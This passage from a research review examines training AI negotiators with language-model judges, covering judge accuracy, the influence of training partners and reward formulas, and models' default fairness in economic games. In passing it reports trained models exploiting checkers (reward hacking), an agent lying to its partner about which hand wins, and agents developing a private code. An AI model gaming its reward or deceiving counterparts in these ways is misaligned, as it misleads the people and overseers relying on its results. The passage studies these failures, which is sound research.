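Kwon and colleagues also asked how many labelled negotiations the supervised model would need to match the judge. They added examples, half labelled Yes and half No, to its original three and found that it needed hundreds more. Their plots go up to 300 added examples for the stubborn and versatile styles, and higher for the two styles that depend on points, with 400 for competitive and 500 for pushover.

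Few users would label hundreds of negotiations to get one agent, so this is a large practical advantage for the judge. But the comparison mostly measures how much the explanation helps. Someone who can write "she repeatedly suggested the same proposal" has already supplied the rule, and a programmer could turn it into a few lines of code that need no examples. The judge's background knowledge would matter more for a style like "considerate", which is hard to reduce to a rule. For such styles, however, the judge's conventions are also most likely to replace the user's, whereas a small network trained on hundreds of the user's labels would learn only the conventions in those labels.

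### Ten users with styles of their own

The pilot study came closest to this situation. Ten users each chose a style, either one of the four already described or their own, without seeing the researchers' definitions. Four chose styles such as polite, pushover, considerate and compromising, two chose versatile, and four chose styles such as stubborn, competitive and ambitious.

Each user then looked at ten negotiations and picked three, including at least one that showed the style and one that didn't. The user labelled each one Yes or No for whether it showed the style and added a short explanation. Kwon and colleagues put these examples in the judge's prompt and trained an agent, then swapped every Yes and No and trained a second agent. Both agents played ten test negotiations, and the user rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent fitted the chosen style. The agents trained on the users' own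 labels averaged 3.72, and those trained on swapped labels averaged 1.56.

The difference shows that the labels affected the reward, since a judge that ignored them would have produced two similar agents. But it is weak evidence that users got what they asked for, because an agent trained to be the opposite of considerate should lose to almost any other agent, including a merely fair one trained without that user's input.

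The average could also hide a failure on the harder styles. If the six users who chose gentle or versatile styles had all given their agents 5, the other four could have given an average of only 1.8 and the overall average would still be 3.72. Those four asked for the styles that a conventional judge would be most likely to soften. Kwon and colleagues report only the overall averages, so we can't tell how the agents did on each style.

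The flipped agents provide some evidence that the judge did not pull play strongly towards fairness. For the six users with gentle or versatile styles, the flipped labels described something like inconsiderate or inflexible play. Those six rated their flipped agents at most 1.93 on average, even if the other four users all gave the lowest possible rating. If the judge had kept pulling these agents towards fair play, users who wanted considerate bargaining should have rated them higher. However, the flipped prompts made little sense. An explanation such as "Yes, because she gave Bob the hat he wanted" became "No, because she gave Bob the hat he wanted", and an agent trained by a confused judge might get low ratings just for playing badly.

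Users would have had to rate an agent trained with no style, or one trained to be generically fair, to reveal a slide towards the middle. If a user who asked for stubbornness rated the fair agent almost as highly as her own, her examples had little effect. Kwon and colleagues already had an agent without a style, which was trained only to score points and produced the ten negotiations that users chose from. Adding it to the ratings would have required no further training. A fair agent would have required one more training run, with a question such as "Is Alice a fair negotiator?"

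Newer work on game agents does include a control without a style. *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026) defines a "default style" in which the weight on style rewards is zero, so the agent pursues only the task. The style weights can also vary, and as the weight on a melee fighting style rises, the win rate falls from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. By trying several strengths of the same request, a user could see whether her agent stopped changing before it reached the style she wanted.

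The choice of examples may also have limited the pilot agents. A user who wanted a considerate agent had to find a considerate negotiation among ten played by agents that played only for points, so she may have marked the least greedy one Yes. Alice also couldn't sound polite when that was the requested style, because the agents negotiated in coded moves.

### GPT-2 as the judge

Kwon and colleagues repeated the negotiation experiment with a much weaker judge, GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Labelling accuracy fell by about 15 points from GPT-3's average, and agent accuracy by 49.

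| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | about 0.75 | about 0.31 |
| Supervised model | 0.50 | 0.33 |

GPT-2 labelled negotiations far more accurately than the supervised model but trained slightly worse agents. Kwon and colleagues don't explain why. If GPT-2 had mislabelled one negotiation in four at random, Alice should still have learned each style, only more slowly.

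Slow learning can't easily explain a score as low as 0.31. Consider an Alice who ignores the request and plays the same way whichever style the user wants. Because the four rules form two pairs of opposites, every negotiation satisfies two of them, or only one if the players tie. If a share t of her negotiations end in ties, her average accuracy over the four styles is

(1 + 1 − t) / 4 = (2 − t) / 4.

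If 20 percent of negotiations end in ties, Alice scores 0.45 without learning anything. She would score 0.31 only if 76 percent did. A judge that always answered No would also leave her roughly where she started, so that can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-2's rewards must have either taught Alice the wrong behaviour or damaged her bargaining so badly that most negotiations failed. Teaching her the wrong behaviour would require systematic errors, but the damage to her bargaining could also come from unstable training on noisy rewards.

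Egashira and colleagues cite a similar reversal in mathematics. Checkers based on language models were more accurate than rule-based checkers on a fixed set of answers, but led to worse results after training because the models being trained learned to exploit them. In Egashira and colleagues' own experiments, a checker that approved nearly correct answers was approving almost every wrong answer by about training step 50.

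GPT-2's errors may not have favoured conventional play. A judge that can't follow the transcript may reward something that is neither the requested style nor sensible bargaining. Separate scores for each style would help show whether the agents drifted towards fairness, because that should lower the scores of the pushover, competitive and stubborn agents but have little effect on the versatile ones. Kwon and colleagues report only the average over all four styles.

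### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Nobody can repeat the original experiments exactly, because text-davinci-002 became unavailable on January 4, 2024, as OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced. The prompts and training code that Kwon and colleagues released are still public, so a researcher could send the same prompts to a newer model. No one appears to have published such a rerun, or a close copy of the three tasks, with a judge from 2025 or 2026.

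The closest experiments differ from this setup in important ways. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used a reward based on deals and money, and a trained buyer earned nearly twice as much of it as GPT-5.4. The seller's persona prompt made it stubborn, but no judge checked the buyer's style. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) evaluates models as players in matrix games by whether they maximise total welfare. Across its six games, total welfare, Rawlsian welfare and a third measure gave the same best outcomes in 90 percent of scenarios and disagreed only in Chicken. A new judge could therefore do well on most of these scenarios without distinguishing one objective from another, as in the original matrix games.

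The judge must notice repetition to apply the stubborn rule, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested how well models do this in records of agents using websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found about 95 percent of the repetitive runs, and about 82 percent of the runs it flagged were repetitive. GPT-4o mini found only 46 percent with one form of input and 19 percent with another, although most of the runs it flagged were repetitive. As a judge of stubbornness, it might leave most stubborn negotiations unrewarded. That would probably slow Alice's learning more than mislead her, since missed rewards did much less harm than false ones in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

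*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 judgements of whether a piece of work met one stated criterion. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on work that meets the criterion and on work that doesn't. Youden's index, J, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

| Judge and type of work | Balanced accuracy | J |
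|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, research reports | 94.7% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4, coding records | 89.4% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, research reports | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, research reports | 51.6% | 0.03 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the human annotators, who scored 94.5 percent on reports and 90.5 percent on coding. A model's size no longer reliably indicates how accurate it is as a judge, as the last two models are about equally large. The weaker judges were more sensitive to changes in the prompt, so the drops that Kwon and colleagues measured with GPT-3 may be smaller with a strong 2026 judge. However, the coding records were far longer than a negotiation over hats and books.

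In one example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the criterion is whether the assistant avoids revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to paste the key but reveals a hidden rule while doing so. The judge wrongly answers Yes because the assistant refused to reveal secrets, basing its answer on generally good conduct rather than the criterion. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preferences, so their scores don't cover a request like "be considerate".

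Models agree with people less closely on bargaining itself. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reports moderate agreement between models and experts on eight tactics in the board game Diplomacy. The best results came from a prompt with both instructions and examples. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1's labels for bargaining strategies had an average agreement of 0.62 with people's labels, and people also agreed with one another only moderately. When people read a style differently, a judge can't be expected to match every user.

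Rerunning the original tasks would be a small job by 2026 standards. The ultimatum game would take 250 verdicts (50 offers for each of five users), and the matrix games would take 32 prompts (four games, four objectives and two orders). Training four negotiation styles three times each on 250 contexts would take about 3,000 verdicts. The most useful rerun would leave out the explanations that state the rules, because a strong current judge could probably easily apply a rule printed in its prompt.

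## What the learner and its partner add

Even when Kwon and colleagues computed the reward from the ground-truth rules, their negotiators missed the requested style 16 percent of the time. Those failures must have come from the way Alice learns, the human dialogues she first imitated, the items they negotiated over, or her partner Bob. Experiments that compute the reward from points or prices show how strong these influences can be, and they serve as a control because the language-model judge can't have caused any drift in them.

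### A partner who agrees too easily

Alice and Bob both start as imitations of the people in the DealOrNoDeal dialogues, and about 80 percent of those dialogues end in agreement. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (*Be Selfish, But Wisely*, 2023) argue that a program trained to imitate these people becomes too agreeable. An agent trained to score points against that program never learns that a real partner might walk away, so it never learns to concede.

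In one of their sample negotiations, the players divide two books, a hat and three balls. Bob values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the books at 0. Alice asks for the hat and all the balls, and Bob replies "deal". She scores 8 and he scores 0, the same as he would have scored by refusing. People who negotiated with the points-trained agents that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 were less willing to give in, and often took 0 points instead. Chawla and colleagues found that two copies of such an agent get stuck, each repeating its demand.

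In Kwon and colleagues' experiments, Bob comes from the same human data. He can refuse, as he did with the stubborn Alice, but he gave the competitive Alice a 10–3 deal as soon as she insisted. Her average lead of 2.92 points was measured against Bob and might shrink against people.

### Selfish and fair rewards

Chawla and colleagues used Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, with points in place of money, as the reward to change how their agents bargained. The function takes the agent's score x and subtracts α times the gap if the partner's score y is higher, or β times the gap if y is lower. The selfish agent has α = β = 0, so its reward is its own score. The fair agent has α = β = 0.75, so any gap reduces its reward.

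When the fair agent is ahead, its reward simplifies to 0.25x + 0.75y, so an extra point for its partner is worth three times as much as one of its own. When it is behind, the reward is 1.75x − 0.75y. In the earlier negotiation over the book, the hat and the three balls, winning 10–3 earns the selfish agent 10 and the fair agent 4.75. Losing 3–10, as the trained pushover did, earns the selfish agent 3 and the fair agent −2.25, so the fair agent would do better to walk away with 0.

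Chawla and colleagues also varied the partner. They trained a selfish and a fair agent against the imitator, then trained four more agents with those two as fixed partners. A negotiation that reached 20 utterances counted as a failure, and both sides got 0 points. Each of the six agents then negotiated with nearly 100 people.

| Reward | Partner in training | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
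|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

The training partner made a large difference under the selfish reward but hardly mattered under the fair one. A selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent reached far more deals, and the people it negotiated with earned about as many points as it did. Chawla and colleagues argue that an uncompromising partner exposes the agent to failed negotiations, which earn nothing, so it learns to make concessions.

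The third agent in the table was rewarded only for its own points, but someone who saw only the scores would probably take it for a fair one. In one of its negotiations, the person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent settled for a ball and two hats, which gave it 7 points to the person's 10. Under Kwon and colleagues' rule, that would count as pushover play. A user who had asked a judge to train a selfish negotiator and got this agent might well have suspected the judge of preferring fairness.

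In negotiations that ended in a deal, the selfish agents averaged 6.79 points against 6.28 for the fair agents. But people could walk away, and when failed negotiations were included, the six agents' own scores did not differ significantly. Training one agent against a range of partners might teach it when to hold out and when to concede, but Chawla and colleagues found this training unstable.

### Cooperative, mixed and competitive versions of one game

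Those agents were small networks trained on human dialogues. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, instead started from GPT-3.5, without showing it any sample negotiations, and gave it the reward

R = X + λY,

where X is its own score and Y its partner's. With λ = 0 the game is the ordinary mixed one, with λ = 1 both players want the highest total, and with λ = −1 each wants the largest lead. In every round of training, the model played 500 games against itself. Liao and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the dialogues that had earned an above-average reward, and repeated this up to ten times.

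| Version | Reward against a copy of itself | Reward with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The cooperative rewards add up two players' points, so the rows are on different scales. Both gains came mostly from reaching agreement more often. In the mixed game, the model reached a deal with a copy of itself in 6.8 percent of games before training and 96.4 percent after. Dividing the average scores by these rates gives about 6 points per deal both before and after training. In games with people, the upward trend in scores disappeared once Liao and colleagues excluded failed negotiations. The reward for points taught GPT-3.5 to follow the rules and close deals, but very little about negotiating better terms.

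In the strictly competitive version, two copies of a model can't both be ahead, so their rewards always average 0, the same reward as a failed negotiation. With few positive scores to learn from, the model began submitting the items its opponent should receive instead of its own share. Two copies that both do this still produce matching proposals, so agreement between them rose, but in preliminary games with people, about 95 percent of negotiations failed.

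This model had learned a private code, but its deal rate alone makes it look extraordinarily stubborn. Kwon and colleagues' competitive Alice could not develop such a code with Bob because he stayed fixed while she learned. That may be one reason she still reached a deal in 88 percent of her negotiations.

### From cooperative to greedy

Newer models are much more polite than GPT-3.5, and many tend to cooperate before any training on a game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency persists after reinforcement learning. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against themselves in three social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by being selfish but both do worse if both are selfish. Each player's reward was its own payoff.

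One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with its two actions renamed A and B. Every model initially earned more than the payoff for constant defection, but its earnings gradually fell to that level. The models also ended up playing greedily in the other two games, although the Llama and Gemma models played those games badly at first and had no cooperative phase.

The game Trust-and-Split shows the size of the loss. In each round, two players divide ten coins. A private hand of rock, paper or scissors determines who values a coin at 10 and who values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both submit their claims. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 or 5, for an average of 27.5 per round. If they always give all the coins to whoever values them more, the average is 50.

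Agents trained on their own payoff averaged 27.5 with one another, while agents trained by the same algorithm on the sum of both payoffs averaged 49.9. The learner could evidently reach either extreme, depending on the reward. The greedy agents also told each other the truth about their hands before claiming all the coins, so a judge that read only the messages might have labeled them cooperative.

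Piche and colleagues then kept the selfish reward and changed the partner. The agent learned to take most of the value when playing against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, run with little reasoning. It sometimes lied about which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted these claims. Another agent trained on the same selfish reward learned to cooperate when its fixed partner rewarded cooperation and punished greed.

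That partner came from a training method called Advantage Alignment. The method encourages actions that help the other player if the agent has recently done well, and discourages them if it has done badly. The resulting agents averaged 26.2 against greedy opponents, who got 30.0. Unconditional cooperators got 17.5 against greedy opponents, who got 50.6. But two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs still ended in greedy play, although the runs differed only in random seed. Kwon and colleagues trained three runs per style, so one unlucky run could have changed an average considerably.

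### A buyer rewarded only for the price

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the reward comes from the final price. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model buys household goods from another copy of the same model, which cannot sell below its private cost. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost C and the agreed price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

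For example, with a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, paying $35 earns a reward of 0.75. A failed negotiation earns 0, and an offer above the budget ends the episode with −1.

The buyer's manner changed several times during training, though its reward stayed the same, so its style depended on when training stopped. Over the first 12 iterations it made lower and lower opening offers. From iteration 12 to 20 it refused to compromise, and many negotiations failed. It then opened a little higher and made more deals until about iteration 30. After that its opening offers fell again, but it negotiated for longer and still closed about 90 percent of the possible deals.

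With a $56 budget for one product, the untrained model opened at $50 and offered $56 on its second turn. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and bought at $30.

The experiment also gave the seller three hostile persona prompts that the buyer had not trained against. The table shows each buyer's average reward.

| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
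|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |

Against the unyielding seller, the trained buyer captured 13 percent of the available savings in the deals it reached, compared with under 2 percent for GPT-5.4. Both figures are far below the 84 percent the trained buyer captured from the ordinary seller. The same model can therefore appear ruthless or nearly helpless depending on its partner, so reports of style tests need to identify the partner.

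### Where the agent starts

Rewards strengthen a behaviour slowly if the agent rarely tries it. Suppose an agent chooses between two ways of opening and uses the rewarded one with probability p. In the simplest form of REINFORCE, the average update towards that opening is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and 0.029 when p is 3 percent, which makes the update almost nine times weaker.

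Hua, Huang and colleagues ran into this problem with a 4-billion-parameter model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). The model learned DealOrNoDeal from a computed reward alone, raising its score from 0.583 to 0.656. But reinforcement learning alone made no progress on haggling over goods from Craigslist, because the model hardly ever tried a tough opening offer. It first had to imitate examples of such offers. Training eventually raised the share of its opening offers as a buyer that were below the target price from 3 to 78 percent.

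Alice trained on far fewer negotiations than most of these agents. Kwon and colleagues made one pass through 250 negotiation contexts, while Chawla and colleagues' agents trained on nearly 16,000 negotiations. A style Alice used 3 percent of the time at the start would come up only seven or eight times in 250 negotiations, unless early rewards made it more common.

Imitation doesn't always make an agent agreeable, however. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first had two Qwen models imitate synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent then brought the number of deals back up but removed much of the advantage. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting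 a losing deal. The models learned to hold out through imitation and to close deals through reinforcement learning, the reverse of what happened with human dialogues and a reward for points.

Small choices in the reward formula matter too. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) penalized sellers 0.3 for a failed negotiation, so even the worst possible contract, worth 0, was better than none. Hua and colleagues built fairness into their DealOrNoDeal reward. The reward always rises with the agent's own points, but it rises most steeply around the best score the agent can get in an efficient deal where neither player would prefer the other's share. If that score is 6 out of 10, going from 4 to 6 points adds 0.28 to the reward and going from 8 to 10 adds 0.18, so the agent has slightly less reason to risk a good deal for the last two points.

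An agent can become polite without being rewarded for it. When Tabacof and Joglekar trained their smallest seller at ten times the usual learning rate, it began 53 percent of its turns with "I appreciate". Its average score rose, but mostly against one of the two test buyers, a GPT model like those it had trained against. The gain was much weaker against the other, Claude Sonnet 5. Tabacof and Joglekar had deliberately kept any model judge out of the reward, partly because scoring individual turns would build in somebody's idea of good strategy.

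### Telling the causes apart

In Kwon and colleagues' negotiations, Alice's reward came only from the judge's verdict, not from points. A user who wants the agent to make money as well as negotiate in a certain style has to reward both, and the two goals can conflict.

Suppose the reward is the judge's verdict on stubbornness (1 for stubborn, 0 otherwise) plus 2 times the share of the 10 points that Alice wins. If she keeps repeating her offer, she gets 8 points half the time and nothing otherwise, or 4 on average. If she compromises, she always gets 6, which adds 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 more to her reward. A perfect judge's verdict is 1 higher for repeating, so Alice learns to be stubborn. If the judge flips 40 percent of its verdicts at random, the verdict is only 0.2 higher for repeating on average, and Alice learns to compromise. Under a reward for style alone, these random errors would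 only have slowed her learning, but here they move her towards conventional play, even though the judge isn't biased towards it.

An agreeable partner can have the opposite effect. Alice counts as stubborn only if she repeats a proposal, and she normally gets the chance only if Bob refuses the first one. If he tends to say yes, she can earn more reward by asking for something he won't give. This may be why the stubborn agents finished 1.36 points ahead of Bob on average, although their reward ignored points. The versatile agents could satisfy their rule with a deal on the first proposal, so they had no such reason to provoke a refusal, and they finished almost level with him.

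An agent might play more fairly than its user asked because its judge was biased, because a noisy judge's rewards competed with a reward for points, because its partner punished its demands, or because it trained too little to stop imitating its human examples. The finished agent's play looks much the same in each case. Its training records are more useful because they contain the judge's verdicts, which an experimenter can compare with the ground-truth rule.

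A direct test would train every style with the judge's verdicts and again with the ground-truth rule, using both the usual Bob and a partner who walks away from bad offers under each reward. If drift appears under both rewards, the judge can't be the cause. If it changes with the partner, the partner is at least part of the cause. Kwon and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward for each style but used only one Bob, while Chawla and colleagues varied the partner but had no judge. Combining the two designs for four styles, with three runs each, would take 48 training runs, or 12,000 negotiations at 250 per run, and only half of them would need a judge. Three runs may be too few if as many as one in four can go wrong by chance, as in Piche and colleagues' experiment.

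## How language models play these games when left to their defaults

When a style description leaves something open, the judge fills the gap with what it already associates with bargaining. Most evidence about those associations comes from studies in which a language model plays the game. Researchers give the model some money and a partner, ask for no particular style, and record what it does. Kwon and colleagues tried something similar with their no-objective prompt, but GPT-3's answers were close to random. Later models have much clearer defaults, which vary more between models than talk of a fairness bias suggests.

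Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) ran an early test in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. They collected 786 short stories with the structure of a known game, such as one about a wealthy man deciding how much to share with an old friend, and asked models from the GPT-3 and UnifiedQA families to choose what a character should do. Among GPT-3 models tuned to follow instructions, the larger ones chose more cooperative actions. Size made little difference in the other models, which suggests that the tuning contributed to the cooperative default.

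Chan and colleagues also asked people and a language model whether each story had the structure of the game it was meant to represent. In the worst case, 85 percent of the stories that were not a Prisoner's Dilemma were judged to be one. Choosing the cooperative action in a story apparently takes less understanding than classifying the story, so a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

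### Selfish and altruistic personas on GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether a persona prompt could move GPT-3.5 away from its default. They wrote three prompts for each of four attitudes, plus three control prompts that were neutral or blank. One altruistic prompt described a selfless philanthropist, and one competitive prompt described a ruthless equities trader. They then varied details such as the names of the two choices to create 450 simulated players, which they ran on three 2023 versions of the model.

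The players played a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each got $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $7 and the other got nothing. They also played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give away and the other, unlike in an ultimatum game, has to accept it.

| Persona | Rounds of cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Share given away, dictator game |
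|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

The selfish prompt worked in the dictator game but seemed to fail in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where Phelps and Russell had predicted minimal cooperation whatever the partner did. However, a selfish player has good reasons to cooperate in a repeated game, so this result may not show a slide towards cooperation. Two of the four partners played tit-for-tat, copying the player's previous move, and one of these opened by cooperating. Against that partner, defecting in all six rounds earns $22 (7 + 5 × 3), while cooperating for five rounds and defecting in the last earns $32 (5 × 5 + 7).

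The same plan is best against the tit-for-tat partner who opens by defecting. Of the other two partners, one always cooperated and one always defected, and a selfish player should never cooperate with either. Someone who knew all four partners' rules and cared only about money would therefore cooperate in 10 of 24 rounds, or 42 percent, which is almost exactly the selfish personas' rate.

The match is partly luck, because the personas were less strategic about whom they cooperated with. Two of the three model versions cooperated about as readily with the partner who always cooperated, whom they could have exploited without retaliation, as with the tit-for-tat partner who opened by cooperating. Only the June 2023 version showed some exploitation. Its selfish personas' odds of cooperating were 1.56 times as high with that tit-for-tat partner as with the one who always cooperated. Still, an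 average of 41 percent alone doesn't show that the model resisted the prompt. The dictator game is the cleaner test, since the other player can't reward generosity.

There, GPT-3.5 was almost as selfish as possible when asked to be selfish, but it was less than fully generous when asked to be altruistic. At least half of the altruistic players gave away exactly half of the money, although they could have given all of it. This may be because the instructions gave every player the goal of earning money for themselves.

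### Equal splits and how easily they disappear

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) ran a dictator game on ten newer models with downloadable weights. Most offered close to half of the pot, whatever its size. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

They then fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the offers. In that formula, β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead (Cook and colleagues call this number α). Suppose a player who holds more than half gives away one more dollar. She loses the dollar, but her lead shrinks by two, so her utility changes by

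2β − 1.

The formula predicts that she will give until the shares are equal if β is above one half, and give nothing if it is below. The models' offers tended to cluster near those two outcomes.

The fitted β (converted from the logarithms in the paper) is about 1.5 for Phi 4, 2.6 for Llama 4 Scout and 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with 0.17 for Maverick. Cook and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.42 for people. The fitted β is above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1 for every fitted model except Maverick.

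The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain. Apart from random variation, the formula's predictions depend on only two quantities, how quickly offers become rarer below an even split and how quickly they become rarer above it. The fitted model has three unknowns (the dislike of being ahead, the dislike of being behind, and the amount of randomness), so different combinations can fit the same offers equally well. The offers do determine whether β is above or below one half, which is enough to separate the models that share from those that don't.

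It is also unclear how much of the sharing reflects a standard of fairness. Phi 4's explanation for an offer of 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. The model seems to have reproduced a well-known finding about the ultimatum game and applied it to the wrong game. In this version of the dictator game, a refusal left the whole pot with the player who made the offer, so that player had no reason to worry about acceptance.

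Cook and colleagues removed the default behavior by disguising the game. They described a currency trader who may offer a buyer a discount and who receives full market value if the buyer refuses. The arithmetic was unchanged, but the offers of both Llama 4 models fell to zero. From the models' written reasoning, they concluded that the disguise works at least partly by keeping the models from drawing on the academic literature about the game.

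A more direct method is a control vector. The researchers recorded a model's internal activations on pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model answered. Offers moved towards zero or towards half, depending on the sign of the multiple. With extreme multiples, even Gemma 3 began to share.

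Personas had little effect on most of these models. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, a job and a home town. The choice of persona explained about 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but under 6 percent in the other models'. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45 percent and justified it in an accountant's vocabulary. This doesn't contradict Phelps and Russell, because their prompts described how the character treats other people, and a model can infer little about how much someone would share from their job and home town.

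### Generous offers and low thresholds

In the ultimatum game, the share a model offers can be far from the lowest share it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, asked six models, without personas, to propose how to split sums from $10 to $10,000 and, separately, to name the lowest share a Responder should accept.

If a user wants to reject offers below 60 percent, a judge might ignore this and reject offers below its own minimum, t percent. It would then label (40 + t) percent of evenly spread offers correctly. The last column of the table gives this accuracy for each model.

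| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share | Accuracy under the 60 percent rule if the judge used its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 76% |

All six models offered more than the minimum they would have accepted. Llama 3.3 offered 44 percent on average but would have accepted 10 percent. Its standard for a Responder is therefore much closer to accepting any offer than to demanding the near-equal split its own offers suggest. In Kwon and colleagues' ultimatum game experiment, the agent is the Responder, so the minimum a model would accept is more relevant to how it would judge the agent than the amount it would offer.

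The models' explanations partly explain the gap. Araujo and Uhlig found that many of them treat rejection as the main danger and give up money to avoid it. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give $9 to an AI Responder. It called this split fair, but justified it by saying that a large offer is likely to be accepted.

A judge that used GPT-5 mini's threshold and one that favored equal splits would both approve of accepting 55 percent, against this user's wishes, but only the first would approve of accepting 5 percent. An experimenter who finds errors between 50 and 60 percent should therefore also check the lowest offers before attributing the errors to a preference for fairness.

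GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024, conceded even more than fairness required in a trading game. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three players coloured chips that each player valued differently and let them propose trades. They ran the same games with 216 people, with the two models, and with a program written to maximise its expected gain from each trade.

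In the version with three colours, groups of GPT-4o players captured 62 percent of the largest possible total gain and groups of people captured 59 percent, but they traded differently. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips. The language models often proposed trades that gained them little or lost them money, sometimes offering five chips for one, and the other players, which were copies of the same model, usually accepted. The maximising program asked for more than it gave and was often refused, but still captured 74 to 80 percent across the versions of the game. A judge with GPT-4o's habits might regard even an ordinary, balanced bargainer as tough, though Qian and colleagues didn't test any model as a judge.

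A strong persona prompt can push play far in the other direction. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu had pairs of models haggle over consumer products, with 100 negotiations for each model and prompt. The prompt for disagreeable agents described them with seven adjectives, including "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the prompt for agreeable agents used the opposites.

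| Deals reached | Disagreeable | No personality | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 18% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4 also closed no deals when disagreeable and 60 percent when agreeable. The disagreeable agents moved off their opening prices and made counteroffers about as often as the others, but they almost never accepted one. Keluskar and colleagues compared them with agents told simply to keep proposing and never accept, and that instruction did not reproduce each model's pattern of behaviour.

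A user who asked for a tough negotiator and got one of these agents might complain that it never bought anything, but she would not complain that it had become more cooperative.

Keluskar and colleagues also tried a neutral paraphrase of the disagreeable prompt and found that the original's negative adjectives had amplified the collapse. The remaining effect varied by model. If "selfish" changes a player's moves more than an equivalent neutral description does, it may also change a judge's verdicts.

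### Models that reason before they choose

Some of the strongest evidence against a general fairness default comes from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares four pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, using 100 trials per game. In its public goods game, each of four players can keep an endowment or put it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally.

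| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperation, Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation, public goods | Share given, dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

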